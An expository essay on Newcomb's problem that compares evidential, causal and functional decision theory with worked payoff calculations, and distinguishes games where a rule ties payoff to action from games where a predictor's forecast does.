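# Newcomb's problem when the payoff is tied to the choice by rule, and when it is tied by prediction

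## What is Newcomb's problem, and how do the main theories answer it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose between actions. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces two boxes, and someone very good at predicting her choice has already decided what goes into one of them. Two ordinary principles of rational choice lead to opposite choices. According to *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nozick tried the problem on friends and students, who split almost evenly, and most thought the answer was obvious and the other half was being silly.

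### The boxes and the two tables

A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box, which is one-boxing, or take both, which is two-boxing. Events run in this order:

1. The predictor forms an expectation of what the chooser will do.
2. If it expects one-boxing, it puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves that box empty.
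3. The chooser, who knows all this and knows the predictor to be reliable, takes one box or both.
4. She keeps whatever she finds.

The details vary between tellings. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) points out that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's text. Later versions made one box clear for convenience, which doesn't change the structure of the problem. Nozick also left the predictor unnamed. The name "Omega" comes from later versions such as Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, where it is an alien visiting Earth. To close a loophole, Nozick specified that the predictor leaves the million-dollar box empty if it expects the chooser to flip a coin.

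The philosopher David Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that the prediction need not come before the choice. He reduced the problem to three conditions: the chooser can take or leave a thousand dollars; nothing she does now affects whether she also gets a million; and she gets the million if and only if the prediction is that she leaves the thousand. Predicting in advance is a good way to secure the second condition, but Lewis allowed the prediction to come during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no influence on it.

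With two actions and two possible predictions there are four outcomes:

| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Many arguments about the problem work from a shorter table, in which the payoff depends on the action alone:

| Action | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,000 |

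The short table leaves out the two cells in which the predictor is wrong, the ones with $0 and $1,001,000. Lewis's third condition is a biconditional (an "if and only if" statement) between the million and the prediction, but the short table requires one between the million and the action. Deriving the second from the first requires an extra premise, that the prediction matches the action, and in Nozick's story a match is only very probable.

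Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes a predictor who may have already filled the opaque box or left it empty, but who may instead wait to see what the chooser takes and put in the million only if she takes the opaque box alone. If the predictor waits, the short table is exactly right. Taking the clear box as well costs her a million dollars, so the choice is easy. If the predictor has already moved, using the same two lines requires a reason to rule out the two missing cells, in which she takes both boxes and finds the million or takes the opaque box alone and finds it empty. It also leaves open whether ruling them out would change what she ought to do.

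### The evidential answer

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the chooser to perform the action whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It scores an action A by

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where S runs over the possible states of the world, u(A, S) is the value of doing A in state S, and P(S | A) is the probability of S conditional on A, that is, P(S and A) divided by P(A). Let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the prediction is correct given the action taken, and the same for both actions. Counting a dollar as one unit of value,

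V(one-boxing) = R × 1,000,000 + (1 − R) × 0 = 1,000,000R

V(two-boxing) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000R

One-boxing scores higher when 2,000,000R exceeds 1,001,000, or when R exceeds 0.5005. At an accuracy of 90 percent, the figure Schmidtz and Wright use, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. At R = 1 the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000, which are the two lines of the short table. For an evidential theorist, that table therefore gives the right values for perfect accuracy and the right advice for any accuracy above the threshold.

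Lewis gives a more general threshold, on which EDT favours one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If the predictor is better at spotting one kind of chooser than the other, the average of its two accuracies has to exceed the threshold. The threshold rises somewhat if a first thousand dollars matters more to the chooser than each later thousand, but it remains low, and a predictor barely better than chance can exceed it. This is why Lewis could treat the prisoner's dilemma, in which two separated people each choose whether to betray the other, as a pair of Newcomb problems. Each prisoner's decision serves as a prediction of the other's, and the prediction only needs to be roughly accurate.

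One trap lies in the definition of R. It runs from the action to the prediction, while a track record often runs the other way, from the prediction to the action. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that one does not give the other. Imagine 100 players. The predictor expects one-boxing from 10 of them, and 9 do it; it expects two-boxing from the other 90, and 81 do it. Nine in ten predictions of each kind come true. Yet 18 players one-boxed and only 9 of them found the million, so accuracy given one-boxing is a half. (EDT would still one-box here, since just 1 of the 82 two-boxers found the million.)

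### The causal answer

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the chooser to perform the action she expects to cause the best outcome, holding fixed whatever the action cannot affect. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, sets out several versions that agree about Newcomb's problem. Lewis's is the easiest to calculate with:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things the chooser cares about depend, causally, on what she does. Two matter here. On one, the opaque box is full whichever action she takes; on the other, it is empty whichever action she takes. If p is her probability that it is full, then

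U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy, R, affects the values only through p. Suppose R is 0.9 and the chooser thinks she is equally likely to go either way. Then p is 0.5, and under CDT, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is practically sure that she will two-box, p drops to about 0.1 and the values fall to about $100,000 and $101,000, still $1,000 apart.

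The theories differ only in the probability they assign to a state. EDT uses P(S | A), which changes with the action, while CDT uses a probability that changes only if the action affects S. An earlier version of CDT, by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, uses the probability of a conditional, namely that S would obtain if the chooser did A. Since her act comes too late to influence the prediction, this equals the probability of S.

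Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, expresses the contrast in the language of causal statistics. EDT maximises E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. CDT maximises E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention set everyone's action to a. In Newcomb's problem, the two averages favour different choices. People who two-box of their own accord mostly leave with $1,000. But if someone forced every player to two-box after the predictor had finished, each would leave with $1,000 more than if they had all been forced to one-box.

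### Dominance, and which states to count

Two-boxing can also be defended without probabilities. It brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is in the box, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is not. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning it is better in every state.

Dominance reasoning is sound only when the action does not affect which state occurs. Weirich's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying helps determine which happens. A player who relied on dominance against Bostrom's predictor who waits would make the same mistake. Two-boxing is still better whether the box is full or empty, but her choice determines which it is.

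That restriction would settle the matter if everyone agreed on the states. Schmidtz and Wright show that the same four payoffs fit a different table:

| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Now neither action dominates. If the first column has a probability of 0.9, one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff. The first column by itself is the short table from earlier, so using the short table amounts to treating the predictor's correctness as the state of the world and then deleting the column for errors.

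The action affects whether the predictor is correct, according to a test that Gibbard and Harper proposed and Dorst restates in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*. A state is causally independent of the choice between A and B when it would obtain if the agent did A exactly when it would obtain if she did B. Suppose the opaque box is full. The predictor would be correct if the chooser took only that box and mistaken if she took both, so correctness fails the test. The contents of the box pass it, because a full box would be full either way.

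If the test uses conditional probabilities, the result is reversed. The chance that the predictor is correct is R whichever action she takes, so correctness is now the independent state, and the contents of the box depend probabilistically on the action. Each camp's preferred table passes that camp's own test, so the choice of table cannot settle the dispute. The remaining question is whether "does not affect" should mean no causal influence or no change in probability.

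### What each side can say for itself

Causal theorists cite cases where evidential reasoning seems absurd. In one of Nozick's cases, as Schmidtz and Wright retell it, Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to a taste for academic work. Joe would like to be an academic, but he reasons that if he becomes an athlete, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis, since nothing Joe does can change who his father is. Lewis later dismissed this kind of reasoning as "an irrational policy of managing the news".

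One-boxers reply that they end up with the money. Causal theorists grant this, but answer that the set-up rewards irrational people. Many also grant that a person who expects to face the problem should become a one-boxer before the predictor makes its prediction. But they deny that one-boxing is rational once the box is full or empty, even if the predictor is certain to be right. Weirich, for example, thinks that reducing the choice to a million or a thousand oversimplifies it, because the one-boxer would still have done better by taking both boxes.

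The two sides compare different things. Comparing the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers means comparing people who mostly faced boxes with different contents. The causal comparison is between what one person would get from each action with the same box contents. Both comparisons are accurate, but the theories disagree about which should guide a choice.

According to functional decision theory (FDT), the chooser should act as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or models it. FDT belongs to a family of views that Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* calls logical decision theories. On these views, the procedure's output fixes both her action and the predictor's expectation, so she should one-box.

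Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020 and reported on the survey in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). Of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question about Newcomb's problem, 39 percent favoured taking two boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one (PhilPapers, *Survey Results*). Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73 percent favoured two boxes and 21 percent favoured one (*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*).

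CDT's verdict depends on the chooser being confident that her action doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they knew this, but see reason to take only the opaque one if they could not rule out an influence. Because the prize is so large, even a small chance of influence is enough to justify one-boxing. Let c be the chooser's probability that she faces Bostrom's predictor who waits until she has chosen, and 1 − c her probability that the predictor has already moved. In the first case one-boxing gains her $999,000 over two-boxing, and in the second it costs her $1,000. Her expected gain from one-boxing is 999,000c − 1,000(1 − c), or 1,000,000c − 1,000, which is positive when c exceeds one in a thousand. Above that threshold, a causal theorist should take only the opaque box.

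## What does a game assume when its rules tie the payoff to the action?

A switch can replace Bostrom's predictor who waits. In 2009 a commenter proposed such a game on the web forum LessWrong, under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Rationality is Systematized Winning*. Omega admits that it used to lie about being all-knowing, and offers an honest game instead. Box A holds $1,000, box B holds $1,000,000, and both have a touch-sensitive surface. If a player touches B, a radio signal makes A disintegrate, and if a player who wants both touches A first, a radio signal destroys what is in B. Omega says the game is the same as before, except that players now know that electronics enforce the rules and have no reason to outsmart anybody.

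Another commenter replied that this is a different game from the classical Newcomb's problem. It might be equivalent to a version with time travel, but the commenter did not find that version interesting. A commenter on the other side argued that only Omega's accuracy matters, not how its condition for box B comes true. Omega is always or almost always right, so in this commenter's view a player who hopes it will be wrong this time might as well hope to win the lottery.

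In Yudkowsky's own statement of the problem, from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega puts the million in box B if and only if it has predicted that the player will take only B. Omega then flies away, and nothing the player touches sends a signal. Leslie (1991) likewise says of his version that grabbing the visible thousand could not make a hidden million vanish. With the touch-sensitive boxes, grabbing the thousand does make the million vanish. These boxes also break one of the conditions that Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, lists for a genuine Newcomb problem, that nobody and nothing can change the contents once the predictor has filled the boxes.

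### One variable or two

Write a for the action and p for the prediction (no longer a probability). In a rule-based game the payoff is a function of the action alone, u(a). In a prediction-based game it is a function of both, u(a, p). For Newcomb's problem,

u(a, p) = 1,000,000 × [p = one-boxing] + 1,000 × [a = two-boxing]

where a bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The first term depends only on the prediction and the second only on the action.

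If the prediction always matches the action (p = a), we can substitute a for p, which gives u(one-boxing, one-boxing) = 1,000,000 and u(two-boxing, two-boxing) = 1,000. The prediction is no longer a separate variable, so on paper the two-variable game has become the touch-sensitive one. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) contrasts two comparisons. Someone who reasons by dominance compares x with x + 1,000, where x is the amount in the opaque box. Someone who assumes the prediction is always correct compares 1,000 with 1,000,000.

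Substituting a for p in the payoff u(a, p) assumes more than the fact that p = a in one game. That fact covers only the prediction and action that actually occur. A chooser has to compare two actions but will perform only one, so she needs to know what the prediction would have been if she had done the other. Let π(a) be the prediction there would be if she did a. She must compare u(one-boxing, π(one-boxing)) with u(two-boxing, π(two-boxing)), and p = a gives her only one of the two values of π.

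Suppose Ann one-boxes, as predicted, and collects her million. If the prediction would have been the same whatever she did, two-boxing would have brought her $1,001,000. If it would have changed with her action, two-boxing would have brought her $1,000. In both cases the prediction matched what she actually did. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) attributes the whole disagreement between one-boxers and two-boxers to this difference. Two-boxers assume that choice and prediction are counterfactually independent, so the prediction would have been the same had she chosen otherwise. One-boxers assume that the predictor would have anticipated the other choice. Writing the payoff of both actions as u(a, a) implicitly adopts the one-boxers' assumption.

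One-boxers can answer that the set-up rules out any mismatch between the prediction and the choice. One participant in the discussion of *Fake Options in Newcomb's Problem*, a LessWrong post, argues this on the grounds that the decision Omega responds to is always the one the agent eventually makes. On that view, the $1,001,000 was never available to Ann. But a two-boxer can agree that nobody ever leaves with $1,001,000 and still ask why. If every player who found a full box happened to leave the thousand behind, it doesn't follow that nobody could have taken both sums. The one-boxers' answer works only if something stronger than a perfect record of predictions rules out a mismatch.

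Calling a predictor perfect doesn't always guarantee even p = a. In the computer version of the problem in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the predictor reads the player's policy, which includes the probability of one-boxing, and a perfect predictor forecasts one-boxing at that same rate. If a player one-boxes half the time, and the forecast and the action come from separate random draws, they disagree in half the games. With Newcomb's usual amounts, a quarter of the games would pay nothing and another quarter $1,001,000. The average payoff is $500,500 whether the predictions match game by game or only in frequency, because u(a, p) is a sum of one term in p and one in a, so its average depends only on how often each prediction and each action occurs.

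### Why the theories agree about the touch-sensitive boxes

EDT evaluates each action by what it would be evidence for. The player is sure to get $1,000,000 given that she touches only B, and $1,000 given that she touches A first, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

CDT reaches the same result by a different calculation. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes a causal agent as imagining each alternative by keeping the world as it is up to the moment of action and then letting it run forward under physical law. Up to that moment both boxes are full. If she touches B, the thousand disintegrates and she takes the million. If she touches A, the million disintegrates and she is left with the thousand. *Timeless Decision Theory* restricts dominance to circumstances that the choice cannot causally affect, and this form of dominance also favours one-boxing. Her choice affects whether B is full when she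 opens it, so that circumstance is excluded. Her choice cannot affect whether B was full before she touched anything, but B must have been full then, and given that, one-boxing pays more.

Functional decision theory (FDT) could differ from causal decision theory (CDT) only if something besides the player ran or modelled her decision procedure. Nothing else does when the rules tie the payoff to the action, so both theories assign the same payoffs to the two choices and recommend one-boxing.

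This agreement holds even if the electronics are imperfect. If the signal fails with probability f, one-boxing still brings $1,000,000, since a player who takes only B loses nothing if A survives. Two-boxing brings $1,000 plus a chance f of the million, or 1,000 + 1,000,000f, so one-boxing is better as long as f is below 0.999. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing with a switch that fails half the time but two-boxing against a predictor who has already moved and never fails, so the difference in its advice isn't due to a tighter connection between action and money.

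### Four strengths of "if and only if"

The sentence "the million is there if and only if you one-box" can mean several things. In its weakest sense, it is true on a given occasion if its two halves are both true or both false. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box, and a player one-boxes and happens to find the million. The sentence is true of that game, even though the toss and the choice are unconnected. Yudkowsky's Omega has predicted correctly on all 100 observed occasions, so the sentence is true of each of them in this sense. The record doesn't include what any player would have found after choosing differently.

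A chooser may also be certain of the sentence before she acts. Leslie's narrator has played the game twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. The opaque box always contained a message from "Professor Laplace" that correctly named his choice. He might well be certain that the next message will be correct too. For EDT, this is the limit case, in which the short table gives the right values. For CDT, his certainty only makes the probability that the box is full equal to the probability that he will one-box, and two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead. It is a further question whether such certainty makes the payoff depend logically on the choice, and the answer bears on Horgan's one-boxing position in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981).

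A chooser can be certain of something false, and she can also be right for the wrong reason. Another commenter on *Rationality is Systematized Winning* suggested that a sufficiently advanced Omega could destroy the contents of a box faster than a human can perceive. Omega would then have the same perfect record as Professor Laplace, so the chooser cannot tell from the record alone which of the two games she is in. Doubt about that can change which choice is correct under CDT.

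Unlike a record, a mechanism or a law also covers the choice that the player doesn't make. The touch-sensitive boxes do this, and so would a law of nature tying choices to box contents. A different commenter on the forum described a mechanism that needs no skill at prediction. A coin toss replaces Omega, and if the toss doesn't match the player's choice, the game starts again. Every game that counts therefore contains a match, even though the box was filled or left empty before the choice. CDT recommends one-boxing here. If V is what the player expects from a replay and the coin is fair, one-boxing is worth half of $1,000,000 plus half of V, and two-boxing is worth half of $1,000 plus half of V. One-boxing is ahead by $499,500 whatever V is, because the replay rule puts V in both cells where the prediction is wrong. In Newcomb's problem, those cells contain $0 and $1,001,000. The short table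 omits them, so it doesn't show this difference.

A mechanism can also tie the payoff to the action by constraining the player. Omega could fill the opaque box and then bolt the clear one to the floor, so that she can take only the opaque box, or leave the opaque box empty and glue the two together, so that she can't take one without the other. In every game, the million is there if and only if she one-boxes, but she has no choice to make.

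Finally, the equivalence can hold by logic or definition. If a game is defined as a list of actions with one payoff for each, a player who one-boxes and receives nothing is playing a different game, rather than being unlucky in this one. A program that computes the payout from the action alone contains an equivalence of this kind. But if the game involves physical boxes, something other than the definition has to make their contents match it, so the kinds of mechanism just described become relevant again.

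If an action and its payoff are tied by definition, the tie holds whatever the mechanisms are, and a tie that a mechanism guarantees holds on every occasion. The chooser's certainty has no place in this order, because she may be certain of a tie that no mechanism guarantees, or unaware of a mechanism that exists.

### From a necessary equivalence to control

One argument for treating the two games alike is based on control. Let A be "I take only the opaque box" and M be "the million is in the opaque box".

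1. Necessarily, A if and only if M.
2. A is up to me.
3. Therefore M is up to me.

The argument relies on the principle that if two things are necessarily equivalent, one is up to me only if the other is. On its own, this principle shows only that both are up to me or neither is. Someone who is sure that the contents of the box are not up to her, because Omega filled it or left it empty yesterday, can therefore keep the first premise and conclude that her choice is not up to her either.

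We can test the argument on Joe, the would-be academic in Nozick's story. In the original, his father's disease and a taste for academic work are only statistically linked. If the link were strict, so that by some law of heredity every child of Stu became an academic and no child of Tom did, it would be necessary that Joe becomes an academic if and only if Stu is his father. His career would still be up to him in the ordinary sense that he weighs the options and does what he decides, so the argument would give him control over who his father is. Since he has no such control, either the argument is invalid or the strict link means that his career was never up to him.

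Whether the argument is valid depends on what "up to me" means. If it means only that M would be true if I did A and false if I did not, the argument is valid, provided that the necessity in the first premise covers every possibility relevant to what I would find. The million is then there in every such possibility where I one-box and missing in every one where I two-box. It would likewise be true that if Joe had become an athlete, Tom would have been his father, but this only describes which facts go together and doesn't mean that Joe could affect who his father is. If "up to me" means that my doing A would cause M, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The player of the touch-sensitive game does control the million in this causal sense, but that is because of the radio signal.

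In a stronger sense, an action is up to me only if I could either do it or not do it with the past exactly as it is. If the million is already in the box, I could then two-box with the million there, which the first premise forbids. The premises therefore contradict each other, so the argument can't be sound. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) traces the dispute over Newcomb's problem to a similar ambiguity. It holds that independent free choice, the stronger notion, leads to two-boxing, while contingent free choice leads to one-boxing. If that is right, a one-boxer who appeals to a necessary match has to give up the stronger notion of freedom, and a two-boxer who insists on that notion has to deny that the match is necessary.

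### Which side comes first

A biconditional is symmetrical, so "A if and only if M" and "M if and only if A" are the same claim, as are a = p and p = a. Sjölander contrasts ordinary equations with the structural equations of causal statistics, which he writes with ":=". In a structural equation the right-hand side causes the left-hand side, so exchanging the sides changes the meaning. To find what would happen under an intervention on a variable, one replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations alone.

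At least three causal structures make a equal to p whenever nobody intervenes. The action may produce the "prediction", as it does for a predictor who waits. The prediction may produce the action, as with the bolts and the glue. Or some earlier condition c, such as the state of the chooser's brain when the predictor examined her, may produce both. CDT evaluates an action by intervening on a. With x again standing for whatever is in the opaque box, the results are:

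| Structure | Payoff if an intervention sets one-boxing | Payoff if an intervention sets two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| p := a | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| a := p | x | x + $1,000 |
| a := c and p := c | x | x + $1,000 |

Under EDT, conditioning on the two actions yields $1,000,000 and $1,000 on every line, as long as the chooser gives both actions some probability. For an evidential theorist, then, the LessWrong commenter was right that it makes no difference how Omega's condition comes true. CDT can't be applied until someone specifies the causal direction, and a stipulated equivalence doesn't specify it. Statistical dependence doesn't either, since, as Neal points out, a prediction can depend on the choice probabilistically without depending on it causally.

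Sjölander's own model of Newcomb's problem resembles the last line of the table. Facts about the agent, including which decision theory she follows, influence both the prediction and the action. In his model the action does not influence the prediction, because the prediction comes first. The original problem would belong on the first line only if the action influenced the prediction backwards in time. Neal says that Nozick explicitly set that possibility aside. Neal also reports that McKay (2004) considered whether a perfect record would be a reason to believe in backward influence, decided that it would raise too many new problems, and turned to the possibility of cheating.

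The order of events does not always show the direction of influence. In the game with the coin and the replays, the coin lands before the player chooses, and she cannot change how it landed. Yet her action determines whether the round counts, which is why CDT one-boxes. When a choice happens is also disputed. Neal cites Wolfgang Spohn, who in 2011 treated the decision as made before the prediction, even for someone who first considers the question after the boxes are full. Spohn's reason was that her deliberation only uncovers a view she already held. That would put the choice before the prediction without time travel. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. If so, the predictor examined the chooser's earlier inclination, and her choice came later.

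## What must a predictor infer, and when can it not succeed?

A predictor who fills the box before the choice can use only the information available by then. Let x now stand for that information, rather than the contents of the box, and let g be the predictor's method, so that the prediction is p = g(x). Let y be everything the chooser considers before acting, including anything she thinks of after the prediction is made, and let c be her method of getting from y to an action, so that her action is a = c(y). The prediction always matches the choice only if g(x) = c(y) for every x and y that can occur together.

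No method g can achieve this unless x settles c(y), meaning that two occasions with the same x always end in the same choice. Suppose the predictor works from brain scans, and two players have identical scans. Afterwards, one remembers an argument for two-boxing and changes her mind, while the other doesn't remember it and still takes one box. The predictor must make the same prediction for both, so it gets one of them wrong. But it doesn't need to foresee every thought. If a scan showed that a player would one-box whatever arguments she remembered, x would settle her choice even though it left out most of y.

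A predictor who knew the chooser's decision process and all its inputs could predict the choice by running the process. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, recovers the classical problem from that assumption and then relaxes it. His predictor has all of the player's data and some more, estimates the probability that she will one-box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The player compares her expected winnings conditional on each action, as an evidential theorist would. The result depends on how much more the predictor knows about her choice than she does. If the extra data add nothing about her choice, she can work out the predictor's estimate herself, so her action is no evidence about the box and two-boxing has the higher expected winnings. One-boxing has the higher expected winnings if she believes the predictor is nearly omniscient.

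A rule-based game requires no such knowledge of the player. *Newcomb's Paradox* (Johnson, 2025) quotes an example that Isaac Levi described in 1982. Before the player chooses, someone draws one opaque box at random from each of two urns. In the first urn, 10 boxes in 100 contain a million dollars, and in the second, 90 do. She may take the box from the first urn together with a clear box holding $1,000, or the box from the second urn alone. The first option is worth $101,000 on average and the second $900,000, which are EDT's values for two-boxing and one-boxing against a predictor with R = 0.9. CDT agrees with EDT here because her choice determines which of the two opaque boxes she gets.

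Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue for one-boxing except when a substitute plays. In their example, a player falls ill just before the show, and a friend whom nobody has interviewed takes her place. The contents of the box still depend on x, but x concerns the sick player, so they agree that the friend should take both boxes. The substitution would make no difference with the touch-sensitive boxes.

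### Predictions that nobody makes

In Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner can take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction instead. Lewis connected the two by arguing that Newcomb's problem requires only a "potentially predictive process", one whose outcome could warrant a prediction of the chooser's choice. A computer could send a pulse of current to a machine that puts the money in the box, or people could fill the box according to the outcome of some process without regarding that outcome as a prediction. The chooser's problem would be the same in either case.

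The clearest example is simulation, in which someone puts a replica of the chooser in a replica of her predicament and watches what it does. Lewis thought an atom-for-atom duplicate would serve, and so might a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. His choice is then the outcome of the predictive process, even if he has never thought about his partner. So g in the notation above need not represent anyone's reasoning, nor x anyone's evidence.

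If the other prisoner is such a poor replica of the chooser that his choice is almost no evidence of hers, both theories recommend taking the thousand, but Lewis thought one might still call this a version of Newcomb's problem.

In *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, Schmidt-Petri (2004) applies results from game theory to Lewis's comparison and concludes that a player should take one box if she will play an indefinite number of times, and both if she will play only once. In a repeated game, the predictor can use today's choice to help make tomorrow's prediction, so leaving a thousand dollars now may bring about a million later. Neal excludes this from the standard problem by stipulating that players have no motive to influence later predictions.

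### Overall accuracy and accuracy for each choice

A predictor can have a high success rate without any skill. Suppose 99 percent of players two-box and the predictor always predicts two-boxing. It is right 99 percent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer. Because it never puts the million in the box, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing. Lewis's measure averages the predictor's accuracy for one-boxers (0) and for two-boxers (1). The result is 0.5, just below the 0.5005 at which EDT and CDT begin to recommend different choices.

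If predictions are statistically independent of the choice, the average of their accuracy on one-boxers and their accuracy on two-boxers is always one half. A predictor that predicts one-boxing with probability k, whatever the player is going to do, is right about one-boxers with probability k and about two-boxers with probability 1 − k.

Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, took the predictor's high accuracy to mean a high overall rate of correct predictions. As Neal reports the argument, Levi concluded that the problem then has no determinate solution, because EDT requires the predictor's accuracy given each action, which the overall rate doesn't supply. Neal thinks it more natural to stipulate these conditional accuracies, which measure the predictor's skill regardless of how many players choose each way. Stipulating them is enough for a thought experiment, but a player who knows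 only the overall rate still lacks the conditional accuracies she needs to apply EDT.

Those numbers can change a lot while the overall rate barely moves. If 10 of 1,000 players one-box, a predictor that predicts two-boxing for everyone is 99 percent accurate. If it correctly identifies one of the ten one-boxers and changes nothing else, its accuracy rises to 99.1 percent. A one-boxer now has a one in ten chance of finding the million, so an evidential theorist values one-boxing at $100,000 and two-boxing at $1,000.

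The predictor's accuracy also has to hold for the chooser herself, given everything she knows about herself. Neal points out that if a predictor is right 90 percent of the time, she might think she has some unusual trait, shared by less than a tenth of the population, that makes its success with other people irrelevant. If it is right 99.99 percent of the time, she would have to believe that only one person in ten thousand shares that trait.

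### What a record supports

Laplace's rule of succession is the simplest way to turn a predictor's record into a probability. It assumes that the trials are alike and that every value of the predictor's accuracy seemed equally likely at the start. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next prediction is correct is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For 100 successes in 100 trials, the record of Yudkowsky's Omega, this is 101/102, or about 0.990. For the twenty thousand games of Leslie's narrator, it is 20,001/20,002. No finite record brings the probability to 1, so a chooser who uses this rule is never in the limit case.

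The rule's starting assumption assigns zero probability to the predictor being perfect. Suppose a chooser instead starts with a 1/2 probability that the predictor is perfect and a 1/2 probability that its accuracy is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After 100 correct predictions and no mistakes, she should assign a probability of 101/102 to the predictor being perfect. A single mistake would reduce that probability to zero.

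EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005, so it doesn't require certainty. Under Laplace's rule, one success in one trial already gives an estimate of 2/3. Johnson quotes the philosopher Andrew Irvine, who proposed in 1993 to remove the paradox by abandoning the assumption that past frequency is an infallible guide to probability. That assumption is false, but the dispute doesn't depend on it, because a fallible guide is enough to justify believing that the accuracy is above that threshold.

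A careful chooser would apply the rule to each action separately. If 99 of the 100 earlier players two-boxed and one one-boxed, the rule gives an accuracy of 100/101 for two-boxing and only 2/3 for one-boxing. If all 100 two-boxed, the accuracy for one-boxing stays at 1/2, the rule's starting value without evidence. An evidential theorist who accepted that number would value one-boxing at $500,000, even though nobody in the record had won the million and the predictor that always predicts two-boxing would have produced the same record.

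The predictor's successes also need an explanation. Viger and colleagues say that if the successes were lucky guesses, they don't guarantee further success, and a player should take both boxes. Their own case for one-boxing assumes that the predictor succeeds because it is sensitive to the causes of the choice.

Omega's record could also be explained by trickery. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Is Omega Impossible?*, the poster calls 100 successes in 100 trials pathetic evidence that Omega is not a con man, since stage magicians can make a signed card turn up in a sealed envelope. Bayes' rule supports this complaint. A superb predictor and a magician who adjusts the box after the choice would both produce the same record, so the record does not change the odds between them and only rules out less successful rivals. For CDT, the one-in-a-thousand threshold from Bostrom's case then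 applies to the probability that Omega is such a magician.

### When the chooser learns the prediction

A chooser who knows both x and g can work out the prediction herself. One commenter on *Is Omega Impossible?* imagines a predictor who asks people what they will do and believes them. Such a predictor might well do better than chance, since some people are honest, but the commenter advises lying and taking both boxes. In a scene by Viger and colleagues, an oracle named Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Neal objects that the contestant knows how such students choose, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty.

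Gibbard and Harper discussed a game in which the player looks into the opaque box before deciding about the thousand. What she sees there reveals the prediction, so p is now part of y. Write s(p) for what she does when she sees the box that prediction p produces. A prediction is correct only if

p = s(p)

that is, only if p is a fixed point of her strategy. With two possible predictions and two possible responses to each, there are four strategies. Viger and colleagues call the last two the cooperative responder and the defier.

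| Strategy | On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always one-box** | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxing |
| **Always two-box** | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxing |
| **Cooperative responder** | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Either |
| **Defier** | Two-boxes | One-boxes | None |

If the predictor expects the defier to one-box, she sees the million and takes both boxes, for $1,001,000. If it expects her to two-box, she sees an empty box and takes only that box, leaving the thousand, perhaps out of spite. Both predictions are wrong, even if the predictor knows exactly what she would do in each case. More information or computing power would not help.

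A rule doesn't have this problem. If the defier faces the touch-sensitive boxes, with the million in plain view, and touches the thousand first, the million disintegrates. The payoff depends on what she did, so nobody has to find a prediction that stays correct after she reacts to it.

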